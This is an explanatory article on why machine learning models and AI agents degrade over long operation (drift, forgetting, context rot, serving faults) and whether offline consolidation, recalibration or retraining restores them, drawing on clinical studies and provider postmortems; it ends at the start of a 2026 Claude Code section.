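# Do machine learning systems degrade over long operation, and can offline consolidation restore them?

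## What degradation and offline consolidation mean

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Such systems flag suspicious card payments, predict which patients will return to hospital, answer questions and write code. They can become less reliable over months of service, or over a few hours of continuous work, and the causes have little in common. One proposed family of remedies is a periodic offline phase, which many compare to sleep, in which the system takes no new work and reprocesses what it has stored. Whether this repairs anything depends on what caused the decline.

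Use alone does not degrade a frozen model, which is one whose weights no longer change after training. It applies the same arithmetic to the same weights for every request. *Change is the Constant* (Visser, 2012) makes the same point about software in general: it does not rust when idle or wear down in use. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Two identical questions can therefore get different answers, but the answers come from the same distribution. The exceptions come from hardware, where a faulty chip can corrupt a calculation and an analogue device that holds weights as physical quantities can drift.

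Users of online language models can get different outputs from the same prompt even with random sampling switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are online, affects the order of some additions. The output therefore varies with traffic but doesn't tend to get worse as the system ages. *Batch Invariance*, a manual page for the model-serving program vLLM, describes a beta setting that stops batch size from affecting the output.

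### Four things that can change

A decline must instead come from further training, text the system has accumulated, the software around it, or changes in the world.

A model can degrade because the world changes. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past customers and then opens a branch in a university town, so its applicants are younger than before. The input x is an applicant's details, and the correct output y is whether the applicant repays. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each correct output given the input. The lender's P(x) has changed, which *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls covariate drift. If a recession then makes applicants with the same details less likely to repay than a year ago, P(y|x) has changed, which is concept drift. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a model was trained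 on and the data it now receives. A change in P(x) may do no harm if the model was already right about young applicants, but a change in P(y|x) makes the model's answers out of date however well it learned them.

The two can be hard to distinguish. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. When 2% of patients have flu, the probability that a feverish patient has it is 0.14; when 20% do, it is 0.67. The right diagnosis for a feverish patient can therefore change because flu has become more common, even if its symptoms stay the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) lists this case separately, as prior probability shift. If flu returns every winter, a model that takes the date as an input could learn the pattern. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "drift" for unforeseeable change, so it does not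 count hotter summers and cooler winters. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term more broadly, to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, so a claim that "concept drift" harmed a system may mean only that its inputs changed.

The weights change only if someone keeps training the model. Continual training means updating them on a stream of new data or tasks, as a phone keyboard might do each night with its owner's messages. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. For example, if the owner moves to Madrid and types only in Spanish for a year, the keyboard's English suggestions may become much worse. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and because none of them are in English, that error doesn't reflect the damage to English. Loss of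 plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after long training. A keyboard with this problem would learn Italian less well than a new keyboard would, even if its English and Spanish were intact.

A frozen model avoids both problems, but its knowledge goes out of date. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma for language models, because updating the weights to keep up with events risks either forgetting or very high costs.

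Many current systems also carry text forward from step to step. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. It works from its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Quality can fall well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for the finding that models recall information from the window less accurately as the amount of text grows. Near the limit, compaction replaces the long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in that summary, drops redundant tool output, and carries over the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary loses details whose importance becomes clear only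 later.

Agent memory consists of notes or records that an agent writes outside the weights and later reads. A household assistant with the note "bins go out on Tuesday" will send a wrong reminder every week after the council moves collection to Thursday. A note can also be wrong from the start. TecnoAndroid's *Claude e il dreaming* reports that Claude, playing the video game Pokémon Red in an Anthropic test, recorded a wrong location near Mount Moon and then repeatedly took the same wrong route. Neither the game nor the weights had changed. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the same work, Anthropic uses "agent memory" for knowledge that Claude keeps from experience across sessions, and excludes weight changes, learning within a single conversation, and compaction.

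Finally, someone may change the service. Suppose a shop uses an online model to sort customer emails. The provider puts a newer version behind the same product name, or edits the standing instructions that precede each email, and complaints start landing in the wrong folder. To the shop, the model seems to have deteriorated. Reprocessing stored experience doesn't directly address this problem; the shop needs the old version back, or new instructions that suit the new one.

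An operator who has kept last year's inputs, outputs, weights, software and notes can tell these causes apart. The first step is to run the old inputs through the old system. If the old outputs come back but accuracy on this month's cases has dropped, the operator can swap in the current weights, notes and software one at a time. If accuracy on the old cases falls after a swap, the component just swapped in is at fault. If no swap lowers it, the most likely cause is a change in the world.

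### Ageing and exposure

Ageing is a rise in a system's error or failure rate with time or use since it was last trained, reset or repaired. By this definition, a fraud detector ages when fraudsters change their methods, even if its weights stay the same.

A long task can fail often without any ageing. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 200 steps it is about 13%. The hundredth step is no riskier than the first, but a longer task has more chances to fail, an effect called exposure. A pause for consolidation at step 50 would achieve nothing unless it lowered the 1% error rate. The mathematics of periodic renewal therefore depends on whether the risk per step rises over time or stays constant.

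Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this constant-hazard model for real agents. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails at the next moment, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard is constant, the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount (69 steps in the example), and an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

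A success rate alone cannot distinguish ageing, where the error rate per step rises, from exposure, where more steps give more chances to fail. An agent whose error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 steps finishes without an error about 13% of the time, and so does an agent with a constant error rate of 2%. Testing tasks of many lengths does not separate the two either, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half 5%, the average risk at the start is 2.55%. After 100 steps, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is 0.13%. The failure rate seems to have fallen about twentyfold, although it was constant within every task.

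*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines this for the curves published by METR, a research organisation that plots agents' success against the time a human needs for each task. Several analysts, including Ord in a later revision of his view, had concluded from such curves that agents' hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape fit a falling, constant or rising hazard equally well. To distinguish these cases, he proposes running each task more than once. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the curve for "both runs succeed" should match the single-run curve at double the task length. If the hazard rises within a task, a single run accumulates that doubled risk in less than double the time, so the curves are less than a factor of two apart in task length.

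On METR's older data release, the gap is smaller than a doubling for all five frontier models, which counts against a constant or falling hazard. On the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The inference also assumes that a long task differs from a short one only in length. This cannot be tested on METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. Human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty, which Zhao accepts as a rival explanation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also claims that agents' hazard accelerates, and advises operators to plan for less than the constant-rate formula predicts.

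### Forms of offline consolidation

Offline consolidation is a phase in which a system takes no new work and reprocesses what it has stored in its weights or notes. The service can stay open during this phase if another copy of the system answers requests. The idea comes from a theory of human memory that Behrouz and colleagues summarise. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly records the day's experiences, and during sleep the brain replays them and builds them into the slower, more permanent store of the neocortex.

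One form of offline consolidation changes the model's weights. In the simplest version, engineers retrain the model on a larger or newer dataset. Replay trains the model on stored past examples, either mixed with new data or in a separate session, so that the old tasks influence the weight updates again. In generative replay, the model produces those examples itself. Behrouz and colleagues build a more elaborate version in which some blocks of the network update often and others rarely. During "sleep", the system activates spare weights in the slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned, then trains on text it generates. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a smaller-scale process. Before the model loses access to old text, it processes that text several times and stores the result in "fast weights", which are temporary weights that change during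 use.

A reset returns some or all of a network's weights to a fresh state. Its main target is loss of plasticity, on the reasoning that fresh weights learn as a new network's do. Whatever the discarded weights encoded goes with them, unless the rest of the network holds it too or further training puts it back. (For an agent, a reset can also mean an empty context window.)

The remaining form of consolidation rewrites the system's notes and leaves its weights unchanged. Anthropic sells a version called "dreaming", which it presents in *The components of agent memory* (2026) as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. According to its documentation page, *Dreams*, each session adds entries to the memory store, which over many sessions fills with duplicates, contradictions and stale facts. A dream reads the store together with transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store, merging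 duplicates and replacing outdated entries with the latest value. It never modifies the original, so a user can discard the new one.

### What would count as restoration

Restoring a system can mean recovering its old skills, its current accuracy or its ability to learn, and improving one may worsen another. Old skills can be checked by repeating the old tests, and current accuracy by testing on fresh cases with known answers. The ability to learn can be checked only by training the system on something new and comparing it with a newly initialised network given the same training. Replay protects old skills, but if a recession has changed who repays loans, replaying last year's loans teaches the model patterns that no longer hold. A reset can restore the ability to learn but reduce current accuracy until further training recovers it.

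Restoration also implies an earlier decline. If a consolidation phase raises the scores of a system that had never got worse, the improvement may be valuable, but it isn't evidence of repair. Evidence of restoration has to include measurements from before the decline, after the decline, and after the consolidation phase.

Testing whether consolidation helps requires two comparisons. The first is with the same system doing the same stream of work without consolidation. This alone is too easy a test, because the offline phase uses computation that the other system never gets. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* reports better reasoning about past text as the number of offline passes increases, but each pass is extra processing. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, one Dreaming job can read up to 100 past sessions, at standard token rates.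 The second comparison therefore gives the system without consolidation an equal amount of computation during operation, for instance to reread its logs or check its work before answering.

The third is simply to restart or retrain from scratch. A degraded agent can restart with an empty context window and no notes. If it then does as well as the agent that consolidated, the benefit came from clearing out the old state, and the reprocessing added nothing. For weights, the equivalent is training a new model on all the data, old and new. Behrouz and colleagues grant that this works but object to the computation it requires, so a consolidation method for language models has to come close to a retrained model's performance with much less computation.

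## Records of deployed prediction models and the effect of retraining them

Much of the evidence on ageing concerns small prediction models, which take facts about a patient or a flight and return one number. Operators often leave these models unchanged for years, and the true outcome usually becomes known, so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes year by year. Most studies simulate deployment by training a model on old records and testing it on records from later years. Only a few follow a system that staff were using at the time.

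### What the 91% figure counts

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four types of model on 32 datasets and reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. This result is the source of the widely repeated claim that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time.

Fifteen of the datasets cover flight delays at US airports, eleven cover individual stock prices, four cover delays at outpatient clinics, and two cover temperature and humidity in Basel. The models were ridge regression (a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), XGBoost (a series of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a neural network. Vela and colleagues kept only combinations of dataset and model that predicted well at first, with an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that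 the model accounts for) between 0.7 and 0.9. They also left out datasets with abrupt changes, to test whether models degrade when nothing in the data would alarm a user.

The researchers used simulation to vary a model's age, the time since its last training. In each of 20,000 runs, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days after that date. The longest gap was half the length of the dataset. They then divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

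Vela and colleagues do not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation, so the 91% may include combinations whose error grew only slightly. The effect of a doubling depends on how accurate the model was at the start. A model with an R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, so if its error doubles and the variation stays the same, R² falls to 0.8. A model that starts at 0.7 falls to 0.4. Elsewhere they call a model accurate while its error is less than double the original, but they apply this limit only to two sample datasets.

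The 91% is also not a failure rate for deployed products, because the experiment involved no products and the 128 combinations are not a random sample of the models that companies use. Of these combinations, 104 use data from airports or stocks, and a storm or a market fall can affect many of them at once. The true rate in practice could be higher, since real data do change abruptly, or lower, since many operators retrain their models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites the figure in discussing how the quality of language models changes with time, although Vela and colleagues tested no language models.

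The models degraded in different ways. On one weather dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, while the neural network was accurate for about a year and then abruptly got worse. Other combinations of model and dataset got worse gradually. In some, the typical error stayed low but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of error widened, so a user who tracked only the average would have missed the problem.

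Some errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even on clinic and airport data with no visible seasons, so a model can be more accurate twelve months after training than after six. Training the neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year made the cycle stronger and its peaks higher, as expected when the training data cover only one season.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data and that its true causes lie in the models, mainly because different models age differently on the same data. But a frozen model's error can change only if the cases change, and the same change can hurt some types of model more than others. For example, if temperatures rise above any in the training year, a random forest cannot predict a record high, because it averages outcomes it has already seen. Ridge regression extrapolates linearly, which works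 if the relation is still roughly linear, and a neural network may predict almost anything outside the range of its training data.

They also argue that random training dates minimise the influence of drift. Random dates stop one unusual year from dominating the result, but they don't remove the drift. A stock price that wanders will usually have moved further after 300 days than after 30, whatever the starting date. The experiment therefore supports a narrower but still useful conclusion, that an operator cannot predict from the data alone how fast a model will age and has to test the particular model.

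### Clinical models over several years

Clinical studies measure discrimination and calibration separately, whereas a single error score combines them. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would then treat too many people.

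Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven modelling methods for predicting acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and death within 30 days among patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Every method kept its discrimination but lost calibration. The review *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures for the kidney models, which were built on admissions from 2003 and applied to new patients up to 2012. Their c-statistics stayed around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a model that kept predicting the old rate would have overestimated the average risk by about a quarter.

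No type of model reliably degrades the slowest. In Davis's data, random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than the regression models. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, more so than the tree-based models.

The same review on validation gives a starker example, EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. The formula was fixed, so the patients' recorded risk factors must have increased, whether because they were sicker or because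 hospitals recorded more of their illnesses. P(x) had shifted toward higher-risk patients while P(y|x), the chance of death for patients with the same recorded risk factors, had fallen, and both changes made the overestimate worse.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in live use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The largest predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within a day, and made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 in validation before launch, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71, which means that it increasingly overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones. A sepsis model declined similarly. A radiology model's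 AUROC fell further, from 0.86 to 0.79, but its calibration worsened less.

As the models' calibration declined, more inputs were missing at the time of prediction and others arrived late. These changes were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patient demographics were. This is only an association, observed in four anonymous systems at one organisation. If it is causal, the direct fix is to get the missing laboratory values to the model on time, whereas retraining would only adapt the model to work without them.

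Other models have stayed accurate for years. Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) tested a model that predicts self-harm after a mental health visit. The model was built on visits from 2009 to mid-2015 and tested on about 13.1 million visits from late 2015 to 2019. The AUROC was 0.851 in the original data and between 0.840 and 0.849 in the new data, and calibration was similar. New models built for each year did no better. The health systems were introducing suicide prevention programmes during the test period, which might have made the model less accurate.

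A model's AUROC can stay steady while its alerts place a growing burden on staff. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on later records from two German hospitals, whose datasets held about 190,000 and 181,000 cases. AUROC did not change significantly in any year, including the pandemic years. At one hospital, however, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Patients' records had grown longer, which the researchers think is the likely reason. They judged the models' clinical usefulness unchanged. Several of them work for Dedalus, a healthcare software company, and the test used stored records, so staff did not have to respond to the extra alerts.

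### How a language model's knowledge dates

A frozen language model goes out of date in a similar way, because its training text ends at a cutoff date. If a country elects a new president a month later, the model will still name the old one, with no sign that the answer is outdated.

A language model's knowledge can also be out of date about changes made before its training cutoff. Suppose a software library renames a function shortly before the cutoff. The training text includes the announcement, but it also includes thousands of programs that use the old name, so the model may keep using that name. Trišović cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which code-writing models used deprecated functions, which a library's developers have marked for retirement, at rates of 25–38%. She also cites work that attributes the persistence of outdated facts partly to how often the training text repeats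 them.

A model can get recent facts wrong because they came too late for its training text, or because older text outnumbers the text that mentions them. An overall error rate does not separate these causes, but a time-split test does. The tester writes equally hard questions about each month and plots accuracy against the date of the fact. A sharp fall at the training cutoff suggests missing text, while a gradual decline in the months before it suggests thin coverage of recent events. If text is missing, an operator can give the model current documents or a search tool, or train it further on newer text.

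This kind of ageing is easy to confuse with a fall in popularity. Trišović's study counts how many scientific papers use each of 62 language models, and defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. Researchers may be moving to better models while the old ones perform as well as before. A hosted model can also change because its provider replaces it, which is unrelated to the date of its knowledge.

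### Recalibrating, refitting and retraining

Regular retraining is the obvious offline repair for a model that has become outdated. Engineers use the outcomes recorded since the last training to train a new version, and most of the improvement comes from these new outcomes.

The smallest repair is recalibration, which leaves the model as it is and corrects its output. It works on log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability:

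new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Recalibrating the intercept means estimating the intercept a from recent cases while the slope b stays at 1. This raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk without changing their ranking. Estimating both a and b also corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. Refitting keeps the same inputs and type of model but estimates every coefficient again from recent data. Full retraining fits a new model to old and new data together, and engineers may also add inputs or change the type of model. Each method can correct more kinds of error than the one before it but needs more data.

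Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured this trade-off in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score that estimates the probability that a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year, using US school students' answers in 2015 to questions about matters such as bullying, sleep and alcohol. They then applied the score unchanged to the national surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The sample for all five years was 68,682 students. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 throughout.

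In the 2017 survey, about 7.4% of students reported an attempt, while the frozen score predicted about 8.9% on average. The score ranked students well, and its calibration slope was 0.996, close to the ideal of 1. Only the intercept was off, by −0.266, so the obvious correction is to add −0.266 to the log-odds of each prediction. This multiplies the odds by e^−0.266, or about 0.77. A student with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.19, a corrected risk of about 16%. A prediction of 10% becomes about 8%.

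In practice, an agency must estimate *a* from a sample. Ma and colleagues gave each repair method a sample of 1,000 students from the new survey, of whom typically 79 to 114 had reported an attempt, and tested the result on other students. They repeated this 50 times. The table shows the size of the frozen score's intercept error (ideally 0), then the median size of that error and the median AUROC after each repair.

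| Survey | Intercept error, frozen | Intercept error, recalibrated | Intercept error, refitted | AUROC, recalibrated | AUROC, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.266 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.859 | 0.847 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| 2021 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| 2023 | 0.148 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.858 | 0.844 |

Recalibration and refitting both removed most of the error in 2017, but refitting also made the ranking worse, because it had to estimate weights for 14 questions from about 79 attempts. In 2021 the frozen score was already well calibrated, and both repairs made it slightly worse. A correction estimated from 1,000 students is typically off by about 0.05, so it helps only when the original error is clearly larger than that. With 250 students, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and recalibration did better than refitting in all 50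 repetitions for every survey.

Ma and colleagues also built a model from the 2021 survey, but when they applied it to 2023, its intercept was off by about as much as that of the 2015 score (−0.157 against −0.148). The data came from anonymous surveys, not a screening service, and the response rate fell to 35% in 2023, so some of the apparent drift may reflect who chose to answer.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested repeated updates to a model that predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on patients from 2007 to 2009 and simulated updates through 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015. They compared strategies by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The score was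 0.118 without updates, 0.113 with quarterly recalibration and 0.118 with quarterly refitting. Quarterly refitting also reduced the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.570. Each refit had to estimate 15 numbers from a quarter's data, which contained only about 60 deaths.

Quarterly refitting had failed mainly for lack of data, since refitting improved when it had more. Refitting every two years on all the patients since the last update reached 0.114, the same as recalibration on that schedule. Refitting every quarter on that quarter's patients and those from the previous seven quarters reached 0.113.

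These gains are modest in absolute terms. About 13.2% of the patients died, and predicting that same risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.132 × 0.868, or about 0.115. The model without updates did worse than this, and the best updated versions did only slightly better. Updating corrected the average predicted risk, but the model still could not distinguish well between patients who died and those who survived.

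Refitting is sometimes the better choice. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a paper on early pregnancy outcomes, statistical tests favoured refitting over recalibration. The original model had a Brier score of 0.172 on later patients, which recalibration reduced to 0.158 and refitting to 0.157. Adding the hormone progesterone as an input and changing the form of the model reduced it to 0.150. Recalibration therefore gave most of the improvement with much less complexity, and much of the rest came from the new input.

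### Fixed schedules and triggers

An operator who follows a fixed schedule updates the model every quarter or every year, whether or not the model needs it. The score that US hospitals used to allocate donor lungs was updated much less often. It was adopted in 2005 and first updated in 2010, then again in 2015. Frequent updates limit how far a model can drift, but each one adds estimation noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* includes a simulation with constant, steadily rising and steadily falling event rates. When the rate was constant, every updating method left the model further from ideal calibration than not updating it. When the rate rose or fell, the intercept of a model that was never updated moved further from zero at each check.

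The alternative is to update a model only when a test detects a problem. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how Davis and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart catheter procedure. Over six years, their monitoring system prompted one retraining and two recalibrations. This gave better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

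A test that triggers model updates can mislead when it has too little data or too much. Schnellinger and colleagues tried a procedure that tests each quarter whether to keep the model, recalibrate it or refit it. With one quarter of data at a time, it made 12 updates instead of 24, but five of those were refits, and its Brier score of 0.116 was worse than that of plain recalibration. Ma and colleagues point out that with large samples, a test can detect an error too small to affect any decision. They advise operators to decide in advance how much error they can accept for their use of the score.

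Operators could also monitor the inputs, which they see immediately, but this risks false alarms. In the experiment by Vela and colleagues, one model of clinic delays stayed accurate for years despite a downward drift in the data, so an alarm on its inputs would have prompted a needless retraining. Operators can use input monitoring to decide when to look more closely, but they still need outcomes to decide on the repair.

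### Late outcomes and feedback

Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay was shortest for the intensive care model, at one to three days, and longest for an outpatient diagnosis model, at two to eight weeks. The transplant study updates its model on patients from the first quarter of 2010 and tests it on patients from the second, as if each patient's one-year outcome were available at once. A hospital would not know all the outcomes for the first-quarter patients until the spring of 2011. The quarterly updates would therefore always have been about a year behind, so the simulation probably overstates their benefit.

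Some outcomes are never recorded. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly rejects people from a certain neighbourhood, no repayments from that neighbourhood enter the next training set, so repeated retraining cannot correct the mistake. The lender would have to approve some of these applicants to learn whether they repay.

A model can also change the outcomes used to train its successor. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, and 400 of them will deteriorate without early treatment. A good model estimates their risk at 40%, which is above the hospital's alert threshold of 30%. Doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the deteriorations, so the records show only 200. A successor trained on these records estimates the risk for the next 1,000 such patients at 20%. Doctors get no alert and don't treat them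 early, so 400 deteriorate. Retraining on those records brings the alert back. Although every version fitted its training data correctly, the hospital would have done better to keep the first.

The same process distorts monitoring. Once doctors act on the alerts, the first model appears to predict twice the actual risk, because 40% was the risk without treatment. An automatic trigger would then recalibrate the model downwards and switch off an alert that was saving people. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a tool called T-MACS, acknowledges that using such a tool changes both the mix of patients and the link between their measurements and their outcomes. This could explain some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured, since ward teams were acting on the predictions.

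Recording who received treatment helps the successor model estimate risk without treatment. But if doctors treat every patient above the threshold, the records contain no untreated patients above it to learn from. The hospital would need to withhold some alerts at random, which is hard to justify when the alerts work. It could instead randomise only among patients close to the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is most in doubt, but it would then learn less about those at highest risk.

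## Case reports from language model services and long-running agents

Users of hosted language models often complain that a model has got worse, but few keep the old answers that would prove it. Nobody records which of a chatbot's millions of answers were right, either. Most of the evidence therefore comes from case reports, in which researchers or the provider investigate one episode.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

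In mid-2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. OpenAI offered each version as a fixed snapshot, so any difference between versions came from OpenAI's changes, not from months of use.

The most widely repeated result came from the first version of the study, which tested whether the model could tell if numbers such as 17077 are prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

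In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost ability in these results. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score 0%, even though neither can tell whether a number is prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite.

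The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The choice of composites may also explain the March version's 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would also score about 84%, so the March version may have had little ability beyond checking the last digit.

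The table shows GPT-4's results on several of the tasks in the revised study.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Research questions through a LangChain agent, correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
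| Opinion survey, questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

In the code tests, a formatting change looked like lost ability. Chen and colleagues asked for solutions to 50 easy programming exercises and submitted the output directly to an automatic judge. The June version put quotation marks around its code, which a chat window would use for display, but they made the program invalid. With the extra text removed, the June version solved more exercises than the March version. Formatting also explains some of the improvement on research questions. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, requires answers in a fixed format, and in March it sometimes rejected correct answers from GPT-4 that didn't follow it.

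GPT-4 had also become worse at following some instructions. When the researchers asked it to think step by step on questions about primes, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. When they asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, from behaviour, which developers adjust through cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning. The distinction affects which repair is needed. A business whose software broke in June could add a line of code to strip the quotation marks, write a new prompt, or return to the March snapshot (which OpenAI kept available for only a few months), and none of these fixes required the model to reprocess its past experience.

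### Three serving faults in 2025

An unchanged model can also give worse answers because of a fault in the software that runs it. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults.

From 5 August, one fault misrouted about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Users who got better answers after starting a new conversation could therefore have wrongly concluded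 that the old conversation had degraded the model. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on all platforms by 18 September.

Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change that caused it on 2 September.

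The remaining fault was in the step that selects the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A patch from December 2024 had hidden the bug, and engineers removed the patch in late August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company rolled back the code and switched to an exact method. It did not report what share of requests the compiler bug or the stray tokens affected.

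Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to detect in a noisy score. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points, whereas a fault that ruined 0.8% of its answers would lower the score by about 0.6 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

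### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, describes the best-documented provider investigation of 2026. The investigation again found three causes, this time in the product around the model. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which is evidence against a fault in the weights.

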